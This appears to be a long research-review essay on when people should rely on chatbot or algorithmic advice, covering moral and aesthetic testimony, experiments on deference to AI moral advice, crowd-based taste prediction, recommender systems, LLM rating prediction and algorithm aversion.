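All the standards so far would allow a person to follow advice without knowing why it was good. Many philosophers think this is a defect when the question is moral. They call being told by someone else what is right or wrong "moral testimony", and describe it as "pure" if it comes without reasons. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives the example of a person who wonders whether eating meat is permissible, asks a friend, and simply believes the answer. It would be fine to take the friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but it seems important to make up one's own mind on the moral question.

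Hills's explanation is that people should aim for moral understanding, which is more than knowing the right answer. It consists of six abilities. A person who understands why something is right or wrong can, in suitable circumstances:

- follow someone else's explanation of why;
- explain it in their own words;
- draw the conclusion when given the reasons;
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case when given the reasons there;
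- give the reasons when told the conclusion;
- give the reasons in a similar case when told the conclusion there.

These abilities help people judge cases that nobody has advised them on. Hills also connects them to Kant's idea that a morally worthy action is the right action done for the right reasons. If a shopkeeper gives correct change only because someone told them to, they do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

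A researcher could turn the list into a test fairly easily, for example by changing the story about the friend so that the person fiddling expenses is the user's boss, then asking what the user should do and why. Scoring the answers is harder. Hills holds that one can only understand why something is true if it is true, so a full test would require the correct moral answers, which are missing here. Researchers could still test something weaker, such as whether people can give reasons that support their decision by their own standards and apply those reasons consistently to new cases.

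The weaker test would favor articulate people. Someone who has just read a chatbot's argument can repeat it even if it didn't persuade them. Others may be right to defer because they lack understanding. Hills recounts the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but often fails to recognize it. When women he knows call a man sexist and Peter can't see why, Jones thinks he should believe them. Peter would fail a test of understanding, but he would probably treat people worse if he relied on his own judgment.

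### The dispute over moral deference

Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, imagines a tourist on the way to a boxing match. A friend says the stadium is on 21st Street, so the tourist heads there. The friend then says that watching boxing is morally wrong, so the tourist goes back to the hotel. It seems strange to take the friend's word about the ethics of watching boxing, though not about the stadium's address.

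McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, argues that this difference is a puzzle for moral realists, who believe there are moral facts that people can know. If such facts exist, some people should know more of them than others, and we would expect asking those people to be as ordinary as asking for directions. Fletcher takes a sharper example from McGrath, in which two people have the same factual information about the death penalty. One thinks carefully and concludes that the death penalty is permissible, then changes their mind only because the other says it is wrong.

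Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that philosophers have chosen odd examples. In a more ordinary case, a couple planning a wedding might ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money. Nobody finds this disturbing, and Sliwa gives two good reasons for doing it. The couple's own interests may bias their judgment, and knowing about a bias doesn't tell them how much to correct for it. The friend may also be better at recognizing unfairness, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

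Sliwa thinks something other than the testimony explains the disturbing cases of moral deference. In one, a man sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether to save the child at the cost of his expensive suit. He is right to believe the friend's answer, but it troubles us that he had to ask. Sliwa also points to ulterior motives, such as wanting to escape responsibility, and to questions so controversial that nobody can identify a reliable advisor. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a related explanation, that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge.

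Hills accepts that Sliwa's factors explain part of the oddity but regards it as unsettled whether they explain all of it. The two positions are closer in practice than they seem, because Hills considers trusting moral testimony less than ideal but not always unacceptable, and thinks some people would do better to find a good advisor and do as they are told.

Sliwa's defense applies only partly to chatbots. Someone deciding whether to report a friend is probably biased, and a chatbot has no friendship to protect. But the defense also requires a reason to think the advisor judges better. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses when deferring to AI is rational in expert domains, where AI systems increasingly outperform human specialists. A patient can ask how often a diagnostic system is right, but no comparable record exists for a chatbot's advice about loyalty.

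Fletcher argues that much of what looks like pure deference is indirect. In an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, someone asks their mother whether to lend rent money to a friend with a drug addiction, and she advises waiting until the friend's life is in order. Fletcher finds nothing wrong with taking her advice, because the child knows roughly what she cares about and can treat her answer as evidence about the facts, such as whether the money would delay the friend's recovery. Most users know much less about what a chatbot's verdict is based on, so they are less able to use it as evidence in this way.

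### Taste and first-hand experience

The corresponding claim about beauty is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) traces it to Kant, who wrote in 1790 that a hundred voices praising a poem cannot force a man's "innermost agreement" if he doesn't find it beautiful. Its best-known form is Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle (1980), which holds that judgments of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and, except within very narrow limits, can't be passed from one person to another. Wollheim contrasted these judgments with moral knowledge, so on this view a chatbot's opinion of a painting would be a worse basis for belief than its moral opinion of an expense claim.

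The principle seems too strict if taken literally. A good photograph lets someone judge a painting they have never seen, and it isn't clear what first-hand experience would add to a judgment of conceptual art. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two alternatives. Robert Hopkins has suggested that a person has the right to an aesthetic belief only if they grasp the aesthetic grounds for it, and C. Thi Nguyen has discussed a principle that people should reach aesthetic judgments through their own abilities. Even philosophers who defend aesthetic testimony agree that it can't supply the experience itself.

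David Hume made the classic case for the opposite view in a 1757 essay, arguing that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics, who are practiced, have compared many works and are free from prejudice. In a story Hume retells from *Don Quixote*, two men taste a barrel of wine, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume also accepted some differences in taste as harmless. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong either time.

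Little of this dispute counts against accepting recommendations, because choosing something to try is different from judging it. Someone can play a song because a chatbot praised it, listen, and then form their own opinion, as Wollheim would want. Deference would be a problem if they told friends the song was a masterpiece without having heard it. The story ending is a harder case. A writer might read the chatbot's ending, feel nothing, and keep it because the chatbot called it moving. That writer has first-hand experience of the ending but doesn't use it to judge whether the ending is moving.

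### AI moral advisors

Philosophers disagree in the same way about how to design AI systems. *AI as IA* (2025) describes two proposals for a moral advisor. Giubilini and Savulescu's version would work out what follows from the user's stated values, using far more information than a person could handle. Lara and Deckers prefer an advisor that asks Socratic questions to prompt users to think more carefully. The first would serve users who want decisions that fit their values, and the second is better suited to building understanding.

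*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential. A chatbot that explains itself might therefore offer people moral understanding as well as advice, though this depends on whether they use the reasons it gives.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this in the UK with everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer offering $300. Participants rated what should be done on a 100-point scale, then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They read its final advice on the dilemma and answered again. The researchers had written the prompts and generated the final advice beforehand.

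In an experiment by Landes and colleagues with 490 participants, a chatbot gave half of them absurd answers to their initial questions. For example, it advised one participant whose teammates weren't doing their share of a project to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plants. These participants rated its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 in the other group. Both groups then read the same sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma, and the researchers found no significant difference in how far it moved them. This casts doubt on the hope that people will defer only to good judges.

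In a further experiment with 663 participants, the chatbot always recommended the selfish option, but its reasons differed between groups. One group read plausible reasons, another read only a restatement of the dilemma, and a third read ridiculous reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. Participants in the first two groups moved toward the selfish option by an average of 8.4 points, and plausible reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons. Participants who read the ridiculous reasons moved about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation if it seems good enough and contains no red flags.

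That may be too pessimistic about the participants. The version without reasons still mentioned that the online buyer would pay $300 and the uncle only $200, which is the main argument for selling online, so participants could have weighed it themselves. A dilemma in which the decisive reason is hard to think of would better test whether people defer.

### Keeping the ability to judge

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure in a single instance, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the system replace one's own judgment. Either can occur without the other. For example, a person might make a good decision with a chatbot's help and be worse at making the next one alone.

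Losing a skill isn't always bad. Ibrahim and colleagues are not very worried about calculators, because they are highly reliable and mental arithmetic is a narrow skill. Sharma and colleagues are similarly unworried that people with GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. In their view, losing a skill matters when people need it to see the world accurately, recognize what they care about, or act on it. Moral judgment is clearly one of those skills. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that LLMs could weaken a group of connected abilities, including critical reasoning and writing, without being reliable enough to replace them.

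To test for this, researchers could have one group use a chatbot for their dilemmas for several months while another group goes without, then give both groups new dilemmas to handle without help. They couldn't score the decisions without an answer key, but they could count the relevant considerations people notice and record whether they reach a decision. The chatbot group could do worse or better. Sliwa suggests that people also learn by asking a better judge, as a junior doctor does when checking X-rays with a supervisor.

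This standard can be too demanding for once-in-a-lifetime decisions. Someone arranging a parent's funeral doesn't need to become good at it. The standard can also reward stubbornness, because someone who ignores all advice gets plenty of practice in judging for themselves, even if they judge badly.

### Variety across a group

Some effects only show up when many people ask the same system. If a thousand writers accept similar endings, each story may improve while the collection becomes duller. Ibrahim and colleagues raise a similar concern that personal advice from AI could lead whole communities to make the same kinds of decisions. Researchers can measure this without a correct answer by comparing how similar the stories or decisions are in groups with and without the AI system.

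But less variety can also be an improvement. Suppose that, of 100 people with a dishonest friend, some would report the friend at once, some would say nothing, and a few would start a rumor. If a chatbot persuaded them all to talk to the friend first, variety would disappear and most people would probably be pleased. Random advice would preserve variety very well, but that wouldn't be a good reason to rely on it. The standard also doesn't help an individual decide whether to accept a particular suggestion, because one person's choice barely affects overall variety.

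### One career plan under seven standards

Nina is a bookkeeper who has planned for years to retrain as a nurse. She has always said she wants work that helps people and cares less about money. Before applying, she describes the plan to a chatbot. It advises her to keep her job, and she drops the plan. A year later she is content, but she can't explain why the advice was right when a friend asks.

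| Standard | Was her reliance appropriate? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Yes | Evidence that she would have been happier as a nurse |
| Her own goal | Depends on the goal | No if she wanted to become a nurse, yes if she wanted a life she liked |
| Earlier values | Probably not | Another value that mattered more, such as time with her children |
| Endorsement after reflection | Unknown | Her opinion after hearing the case for nursing again |
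| Understanding | No | An explanation that she could also apply to a friend's career plan |
| Ability to judge | Too early to tell | How she handles the next big decision alone |
| Variety | No verdict on one person | The number of would-be nurses who got the same advice |

The clearest conflict is between satisfaction and understanding. Hills and Sliwa write about morality, while Nina's question is mostly about what would be good for her. But Fletcher argues that deference on such questions is problematic too. A defender of deference could answer that Nina had been daydreaming about nursing for years and was in no state to assess the plan. If she knew this about herself, she had a good reason to trust an outside opinion, even though she couldn't explain what was wrong with the plan. The defender would still have to show that a chatbot was the right outsider to ask.

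Marcus, another bookkeeper with the same plan, gets the same advice. He argues with it for an evening, realizes that he couldn't stand night shifts, and decides to stay where he is. A year later he can explain his decision clearly, but he is miserable. He meets the test of understanding but not of satisfaction, while Nina does the reverse. A researcher could say which of them relied more appropriately only by deciding how to weigh understanding against satisfaction, which is itself a value judgment with no correct answer.

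Nina's contentment is also weaker evidence of good advice than it seems. If the chatbot had told her to go ahead, she might now be a student nurse, just as content and just as unable to say why. If people tend to end up satisfied whichever way the advice points, their satisfaction can't show that the advice was good. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read the case for or against their plan and following both groups for a year, though few people would want advice about their career to be chosen at random.

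## When other people's judgments predict one's own enjoyment

Someone who picks a film knows within two hours whether they like it, whereas Nina will never know whether she would have been happier as a nurse. We can therefore check advice about taste against each person's later enjoyment, though the right answer varies by person. If a friend predicts that Anna will give a film 8 out of 10 and Ben will give it 3, and they give it 7 and 6, the friend was off by one point for Anna and three for Ben. This works as long as the advice doesn't change how much they enjoy the film.

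People have a reason to listen to others whose taste differs from their own, because one viewer's rating may be useful evidence of how much another will enjoy a film.

### What makes a crowd useful

For questions of fact, averaging many people's answers works well because their errors tend to cancel out. Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, asked whether a crowd can also help people predict their own enjoyment. In their model, the gain in accuracy depends on the combination of a person's taste discrimination (how sharply they distinguish between items they like and items they don't), the diversity of the crowd, and how similar its preferences are to the person's own.

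A simple illustration, which is not part of their model, shows why similarity and diversity matter. Someone forecasts how much they will enjoy a film and then hears another person's opinion. If both forecasts are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight to put on the advice is

w = V(own) / (V(own) + V(advice))

where V is the variance of each forecast's error. This weight minimizes the variance of the combined error, (1 − w)²V(own) + w²V(advice). The advisor's error includes the difference in taste, so even someone who reports their own enjoyment perfectly can be a poor advisor.

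Suppose V(own) is 4, so the person is typically off by about two points. If V(advice) is also 4, the best weight for the advice is 4/8 = 0.5. If a stranger's different taste raises V(advice) to 12, the best weight falls to 4/16 = 0.25, and the combined error has a variance of 3. Giving the stranger's opinion a weight of 0.5 would produce a variance of 4, the same as ignoring it.

With ten strangers, the best weight depends on whether their tastes differ from the person's in the same way. If their tastes differ from the person's independently, averaging their opinions cuts the variance from 12 to 1.2, and the best weight for the average is 0.77. If all ten belong to the same film club and share its taste, averaging cuts the variance from their individual errors from 4 to 0.4 but leaves the 8 that comes from the club's taste. The total variance is then 8.4, and the best weight is only 0.32.

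Advice adds little for people with low taste discrimination. They enjoy almost everything about equally, so they can predict their usual rating and rarely be far off.

Müller-Trede and colleagues tested their hypotheses in two laboratory studies, described in IESE Insight's *Taste Test*, an article from Müller-Trede's business school. In the first, 108 people listened to music in many different styles and rated how much they enjoyed each piece and how well they already knew it. In the second, participants watched clips from short films and predicted how much they would enjoy the complete films, then watched and rated them a week later. In both studies, a simple average of other participants' judgments could accurately predict an individual's taste. The film study is closer to ordinary advice, because people had to predict their enjoyment of something they hadn't yet experienced.

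A crowd of ten to fifteen people may be enough if they have similar tastes but also some diversity. IESE Insight also reports that almost any outside opinion can help with an unfamiliar item, while people who know an item well do better to ask others with similar taste.

However, a crowd can be "wise" without being worth following. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) defines a wise crowd as one whose combined judgment has a smaller expected squared error than that of a randomly chosen member. That is a low standard for questions of taste, where a person who didn't follow the crowd would usually rely on their own forecast, and may know a good deal about themselves.

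### Similar people or the majority

People often have to choose between following most others and following someone who seems to share their taste. In four studies reported in *Receiving advice on matters of taste* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2011), participants chose music based on recommendations. They were strongly drawn to advisors whose past choices resembled their own, and demographic similarity also played a role. Participants with high taste discrimination sought a similar advisor rather than the majority's opinion, while less discriminating participants did so less.

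This difference may be sensible. If someone rates nearly all songs alike, their ratings contain little information about who shares their taste, so an advisor who seems similar may match them only by chance.

In an invented example from *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2017), the choice of advisor changes which film a person watches. Sofia is deciding between *Batman* and *Fantastic Four*, which her five friends have already seen. Bob's ratings match hers exactly on the three films she has rated, though three films are little evidence that they share the same taste. If she copies Bob, she will watch *Fantastic Four*, which he rated 2.5 out of 5, against 2 for *Batman*. If she averages all five friends' ratings, *Batman* wins by 3.2 to 2.6. It also wins, by 3.5 to 2.75, if she averages only Bob and Linda, another friend with similar taste.

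To find out which strategy works best, Analytis and colleagues used data from 14,000 people who had each rated the same 100 jokes. Because everyone had rated every joke, the researchers could check predictions even for jokes a person might not have picked. In their simulations, each person belonged to a random community of 250 and could compare their own ratings of some jokes with everyone else's. They then had to predict which of two new jokes they would find funnier.

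An earlier version of the work, *You're special, but it doesn't matter if you're a greenhorn* (2015), gives the scores for people who had already rated many jokes:

| Strategy | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Copy a random person | 54% |
| Go by the length of the joke | 57% |
| Copy the most similar person | 59% |
| Average everyone | 62% |
| Average everyone whose taste is at least slightly similar | 63% |
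| Average the ten most similar people | 64% |
| Average everyone, weighted by similarity | 64% |
| Use one's own ratings of similar jokes | 65% |

Guessing would score 50%. Copying the single most similar person was barely better than going by the length of the joke, because even the closest match has quirks and may rank first partly by luck. Averaging people's judgments removes much of this noise. Using similarity as well gained only two or three points over averaging alone.

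Even this small advantage disappeared when people had little experience, because someone who had rated only five jokes couldn't reliably tell whose taste was similar to theirs. At that stage, more than four fifths of people did best by averaging the ratings of everyone, or of everyone with at least slightly similar taste. Giving more weight to similar people began to beat the plain average after about 15 jokes. After 75 jokes, broad averaging was still best for only about a tenth of people.

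The best time to switch varied considerably from person to person. After 25 jokes, the plain average predicted over 70% of pairs correctly for people with the most mainstream taste, who had little to gain from looking for similar advisors. It did worse than guessing for people with alternative taste, who had the most to gain from finding the right advisors, especially if some members of their community were much more similar to them than others.

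Beginners may not know whether their taste is mainstream, but their taste in other domains could give them a clue. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022) found that people with more typical taste in sights also tend to have more typical taste in sounds. Someone who often dislikes popular pictures might therefore be a little more cautious about popular music.

The simulations measure how well other people's ratings can predict enjoyment when a person remembers every rating and calculates every correlation correctly. No one does this with 250 acquaintances, so the results don't show how well people predict their own enjoyment in practice.

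### Collaborative filtering

Collaborative filtering uses many people's ratings of many items to predict how much a person will like a particular item. Some versions average the item's ratings from people with similar past ratings, while others use the person's own ratings of similar items. Another version, matrix factorization, learns a set of numbers for each person and each item and predicts the rating from how well the two sets match.

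Most of the strategies in the table are therefore simple recommender systems. Averaging the judgments of the *k* most similar people is a standard algorithm called *k* nearest neighbors. Copying the single most similar person is the case where *k* is 1, and averaging everyone is the case where *k* is the size of the whole crowd. A company mainly adds scale, since its software can search millions of strangers for people like Bob.

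Recommender systems face the same problem as beginners, which engineers call a cold start. A new user has rated too few items for the system to find similar people, so a popular item is often the safest suggestion. The same is true when someone asks a chatbot for a song to cook to without mentioning any music they like.

### A person's own forecast against the crowd's

Other people's reactions sometimes predict a person's enjoyment better than the person's own forecast. Analytis and colleagues cite a speed-dating experiment by Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in which participants saw a picture and a profile with details such as age, height and favorite film, then forecast how much they would enjoy the date. Another participant's experience predicted their enjoyment better than their own forecasts did.

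But a longtime film fan may know much more about an unseen film than a speed dater knows about a stranger. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, tested this with data from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender. In 2023 and 2024, MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they expected to rate films they said they hadn't seen. Members made 26,020 guesses. For 551 of these, made by 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later.

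Chen and colleagues compared these guesses with MovieLens's own predictions and with recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings:

| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of films ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.86 | 62% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
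| Member's ratings of similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Combined machine forecast | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |

Members predicted their own ratings more accurately than any of the machines did. They were also best at ordering pairs of films, but their lead over the three trained recommenders was small enough to be due to chance. The crowd's average did better on order than on correlation, probably because it contains no information about how high each member tends to rate films.

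To explain the members' advantage, Chen and colleagues divide a rating into four parts:

rating = film's general appeal + member's generosity + personal match + noise of the occasion

A recommender with enough data can estimate the film's average rating and the member's average rating well, but it can estimate the personal match between them only as far as past ratings reveal it. Members may also know that the trailer bored them or that they love the director. After Chen and colleagues removed the part of each rating that the two averages could explain, members' guesses still correlated 0.63 with the remainder, compared with at most 0.47 for the machines' predictions. Nobody can forecast the random variation in ratings caused by things like the viewer's mood that evening.

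That noise is one reason the weighting formula can overstate the benefit of combining forecasts. The mean squared error was 0.75 for the members' guesses, after a statistical adjustment, and 0.92 for the combined machine forecast. If their errors were independent, the best weight on the machine would be 0.45, and using both would reduce the error to about 0.41. But a model that used both had an error of 0.69. A bad mood on the night makes both forecasts wrong in the same direction, so averaging them doesn't remove the error.

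The results don't mean that film fans should ignore recommenders. The comparison covers only 2% of the guesses, and members mostly watched films they expected to like. They later rated about 10% of the films they had guessed they would give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had guessed they would give one. Members stayed ahead after the data were reweighted to correct for this, but reweighting can't correct for reasons for watching a film that the data don't record. Members also have no forecast for films they've never heard of, and much of a recommender's value is in suggesting such films.

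The algorithms caught up with members' own guesses in cases where they had the most data. In 238 cases, members said they hadn't seen a film that they had rated at least a month earlier, and often years earlier. Their guesses at how they would rate it correlated 0.67 with the forgotten ratings, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 for MovieLens, matrix factorization and the similar-films method. Most of these films were old and popular, and the members were among the site's heaviest users.

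Members were not very good at knowing when to trust their own guesses. Their guesses were more accurate when they felt sure, but mainly because they felt surest about films they expected to love or hate, and the machines rarely predicted extreme ratings. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for this, members' certainty did not predict when their guesses would be more accurate than the machines'.

Forecasting someone else's enjoyment is much harder. Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yeomans and colleagues in which a recommender system was better than strangers, friends or family at predicting which jokes a person would find funny, although people were reluctant to rely on it.

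### Language models as judges of one person's taste

A chatbot can use information that a star rating leaves out, such as a user's reasons for disliking a film. Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, gave eight LLMs five of a user's past ratings of films, books or recipes and asked them to predict another. Adding the user's written reviews improved the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings for every model in all three domains. Reviews of particular items helped more than general descriptions of the user's taste, so telling a chatbot what was wrong with the last film is probably more useful than saying "I like action movies". However, LLMs wrote the general descriptions by summarizing the reviews, and people might describe their own taste better.

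For films, OpenAI's o3 model with reviews made smaller errors than matrix factorization. Matrix factorization was a weak baseline here because it had only the few ratings per user in the test data to learn from, compared with the millions of ratings in Chen and colleagues' study. For books and recipes, the LLMs did worse than simply guessing each user's average rating. That guess was hard to beat because most ratings in those two datasets were close to the maximum.

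In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026), thirty people in their twenties each rated 300 photographs and answered an LLM's questions about their taste. A system combining an image-recognition network with LLMs used the interview and up to 255 of the ratings to predict the other 45. For each person, five other participants studied the same material and predicted the same ratings. The system was more accurate than the best of the five for 22 of the 30 people. The other participants' average rating did so for only 8, a poor result for a crowd average. Participants predicting someone else's ratings tended to err toward their own.

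The LLMs added little to the full system's accuracy. The image-recognition network alone, trained on the person's ratings, also beat the best human predictor for 22 people, and the full system's average error was 2.3% smaller than the network's. LLMs given only 12 of the person's ratings did less well. GPT-5 beat the best human predictor for 16 people, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 14 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 5.

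The system's predictions were even closer to people's original ratings than the ratings those people gave when they saw the photographs again at least two weeks later. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self. A simpler explanation is that both ratings contain noise. If each rating is a stable taste plus independent noise with variance σ², the difference between two ratings of the same photograph has variance 2σ². If a system predicted the stable taste perfectly, its error on the first rating would have variance of only σ². A system can therefore predict the first rating better than the second rating does, even if it has no information about the person's taste that the person lacks.

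Other tests have found that LLMs overestimate how many things people like or make generic suggestions. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) compared real and LLM-simulated answers to a music survey. Real people liked about 24% of 17 genres on average, and simulated people liked considerably more, whether the model came from OpenAI, DeepSeek or Anthropic. An advisor that expects people to like most things gives them little help in choosing. In *One stout to rule them all* (2026), none of the language models tested could accurately match participants to their favorite beers, and some suggested well-known styles that didn't suit the drinker. Larger models did much better than smaller ones, so newer models may do better still.

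More personal data doesn't always make predictions much more accurate. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested LLM simulations of individuals on a wide range of survey questions, not just taste. Simulations based on detailed personal data were about 75% accurate, compared with 63% for random answers. They were not significantly more accurate than simulations that used only demographic data.

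Neither Ryu and Yanaka nor Abe and colleagues asked people to forecast their enjoyment of something new, and the recommenders in Chen and colleagues' study were not LLMs, so it is unclear whether a current chatbot could predict a person's enjoyment better than that person can. A fair test would have the chatbot and the person each predict the person's ratings of the same unfamiliar songs, then have the person listen to and rate all of them, including the ones they expected to hate.

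## Whether people discount algorithmic advice on subjective tasks

An accurate prediction of someone's taste is useful only if they act on it, and some people may reject it because it comes from a machine. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described experts' skepticism toward evidence that simple formulas predicted better than they did. Researchers now call it algorithm aversion when people give the same advice less weight because they think an algorithm produced it, and algorithm appreciation when they give it more weight for the same reason.

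People have discounted algorithmic advice in some experiments on subjective tasks and favored it in others. In one well-known set, people gave more weight to forecasts about songs and romantic attraction when the forecasts were labeled as coming from an algorithm. In other experiments, people avoided an algorithm's dating advice and didn't want to rely on a program that recommended jokes. All of these experiments predate today's chatbots, and their designs differ so much that the results may not conflict.

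### One forecast with two labels

Logg and colleagues asked 215 people to predict where ten songs would rank on that week's Billboard Hot 100, an American singles chart. For each song, participants saw a graph of its earlier positions, made a forecast, received advice and forecast again. Each exactly correct final forecast earned them an entry in a raffle for $10. The advice was always the average forecast of 275 earlier participants, but some people read that it came from those participants and others read that it came from an algorithm. Weight of advice (WOA) is the share of the distance from the first forecast to the advice that a person moved. The mean WOA was 0.21 with the human label and 0.37 with the algorithm label.

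Another 286 people read a description of a woman called Julia or a man called Mike and saw a photograph of a possible date. They predicted, on scales from 1 to 100, how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find that person and how much she or he would enjoy dinner with them. The advice was the average prediction of 48 earlier participants. The mean WOA was 0.26 when the advice was labelled as human and 0.38 when it was labelled as algorithmic.

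Logg and colleagues then showed the matchmaking materials to 119 researchers, recruited partly through the mailing list of a judgment and decision making society, and asked them to predict the results. Accurate predictions improved their chances of winning $100. On average, they expected the human label to raise the WOA by 0.14, but the label had lowered it by about 0.1. Senior researchers predicted the results no more accurately than graduate students.

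Neither task was about participants' own taste. The song forecasts had a checkable answer. The attraction task had none, because Julia and Mike exist only as descriptions, but participants were still making a prediction about a third person. Someone might accept an algorithm's prediction of what Julia would like but ignore its advice on whom they should date.

The labels also differed in how much detail they gave. In the song experiment, the human label described the number as the combined forecasts of 275 other participants, who presumably knew about as much as the person being advised. The other label described it only as an algorithm's estimate, so participants could have imagined that the algorithm used sales or streaming figures. They may have given its estimate more weight because they expected it to have better information, rather than because they preferred algorithms to people.

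### Dating advertisements, jokes and winter coats

The best-known evidence of aversion on subjective tasks comes from Facebook. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, call a task objective if it involves measurable facts and subjective if it depends on opinion or intuition. They ran four advertisements, which offered dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm, and recorded how many people clicked:

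| | Human advisor | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Dating advice** | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| **Financial advice** | 1.8% | 1.6% |

In a Facebook ad experiment, people clicked on the ad for a human dating advisor about four times as often as on the ad for an algorithm, but the source made little difference for financial advice. Castelo and colleagues had more than 56,000 participants in their two field studies, and the experiment was realistic because nobody who saw the ads was trying to please an experimenter. But the clicks don't measure reliance, because nobody had seen any advice yet. Facebook's software also influences which users see an ad, so the audiences for the four ads may have differed.

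The dating result may not be very robust either. According to Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2024) found little evidence of algorithm aversion in the same two domains, dating and finance.

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared people with an algorithm at predicting which jokes someone else would find funny, a task on which people should have an advantage. According to *It's No Joke*, an article about the research, the test used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, and 71% of the pairs had known each other for over five years. The algorithm was right 61% of the time and the humans 57%, but people were still averse to relying on the algorithm.

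If people only wanted to hear funnier jokes, this aversion was a small mistake that was hard to notice. If each prediction is either right or wrong, someone would need about 1,200 predictions from each source before a difference of four percentage points in accuracy was twice its standard error, and few people have heard that many jokes from one friend.

Longoni and Cian (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts*, found that people may favor or resist AI advice on the same kind of purchase, depending on what they want from it. People preferred an AI recommender to a human one when practical qualities mattered most, but preferred the human when pleasure mattered most. In one test involving winter coats, described by Digital Journal, shoppers favored AI recommendations when they saw practical attributes such as warmth and breathability, but favored human ones when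 they saw attributes such as the type of fabric.

### Choosing an advisor before seeing the advice

Logg and colleagues asked people to revise an answer, while Castelo and colleagues and Longoni and Cian asked them to choose a source. An algorithm may look worse when people have to choose between it and a human. Logg and colleagues tested this with 154 people, who guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Of the 52 who could choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, 39 (75%) chose the algorithm. Having to choose therefore doesn't by itself make people averse to algorithms. But these people were estimating a weight, and the experiment doesn't show what they would have chosen for a question about dating.

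There is still a reason to expect the two designs to differ on subjective tasks. People who choose an advisor in advance have only their beliefs about advisors to go on, while people who have seen the advice can also judge the advice itself. Antoniou's mathematical model makes this precise. In slightly simplified notation, a person's bias toward human advice is

bias = [p / (p + s)] × (H − A) + D

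H is the quality the person expects from humans, and A is the quality they expect from algorithms. D is how much more the person dislikes using an algorithm than using a human, regardless of quality. The person's prior expectation has precision p, and what they can learn by looking at the advice has precision s.

Suppose a listener expects songs picked by people to score 7 out of 10 and songs picked by an algorithm to score 5, and has no other objection to algorithms, so D is 0. Before the listener hears anything, s is 0 and the bias is the full 2 points. If a short clip is as informative as the prior expectation, the bias halves to 1 point. Once the listener has heard the whole song, the bias nearly disappears. But if the listener dislikes taking suggestions from a machine, and D is 1, then 1 point of bias remains however much of the song they hear.

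Readers of the dating ads had only the source to judge, so their beliefs about algorithms could have their full effect. Under the same formula, people can also favour algorithms. If they expect an algorithm to forecast music charts better than a person, A is larger than H and the bias turns negative, as it apparently did for Logg and colleagues' songs. The same mechanism may therefore produce either aversion or appreciation, depending on what people believe about algorithms for a given task.

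### Strangers, friends and oneself

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues had 403 people choose whose answer would determine their bonus before they estimated how a US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. Logg and colleagues conclude that some earlier findings of algorithm aversion may have reflected people's high opinion of their own judgment.

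This looks like overconfidence when people are estimating airline passenger numbers, but they have better reasons to trust themselves about their own taste. The film fans that Chen and colleagues studied predicted their own ratings more accurately than any of the recommenders did. If participants in a study chose their own judgment over an algorithm's forecast of what they would like, they might be right to do so.

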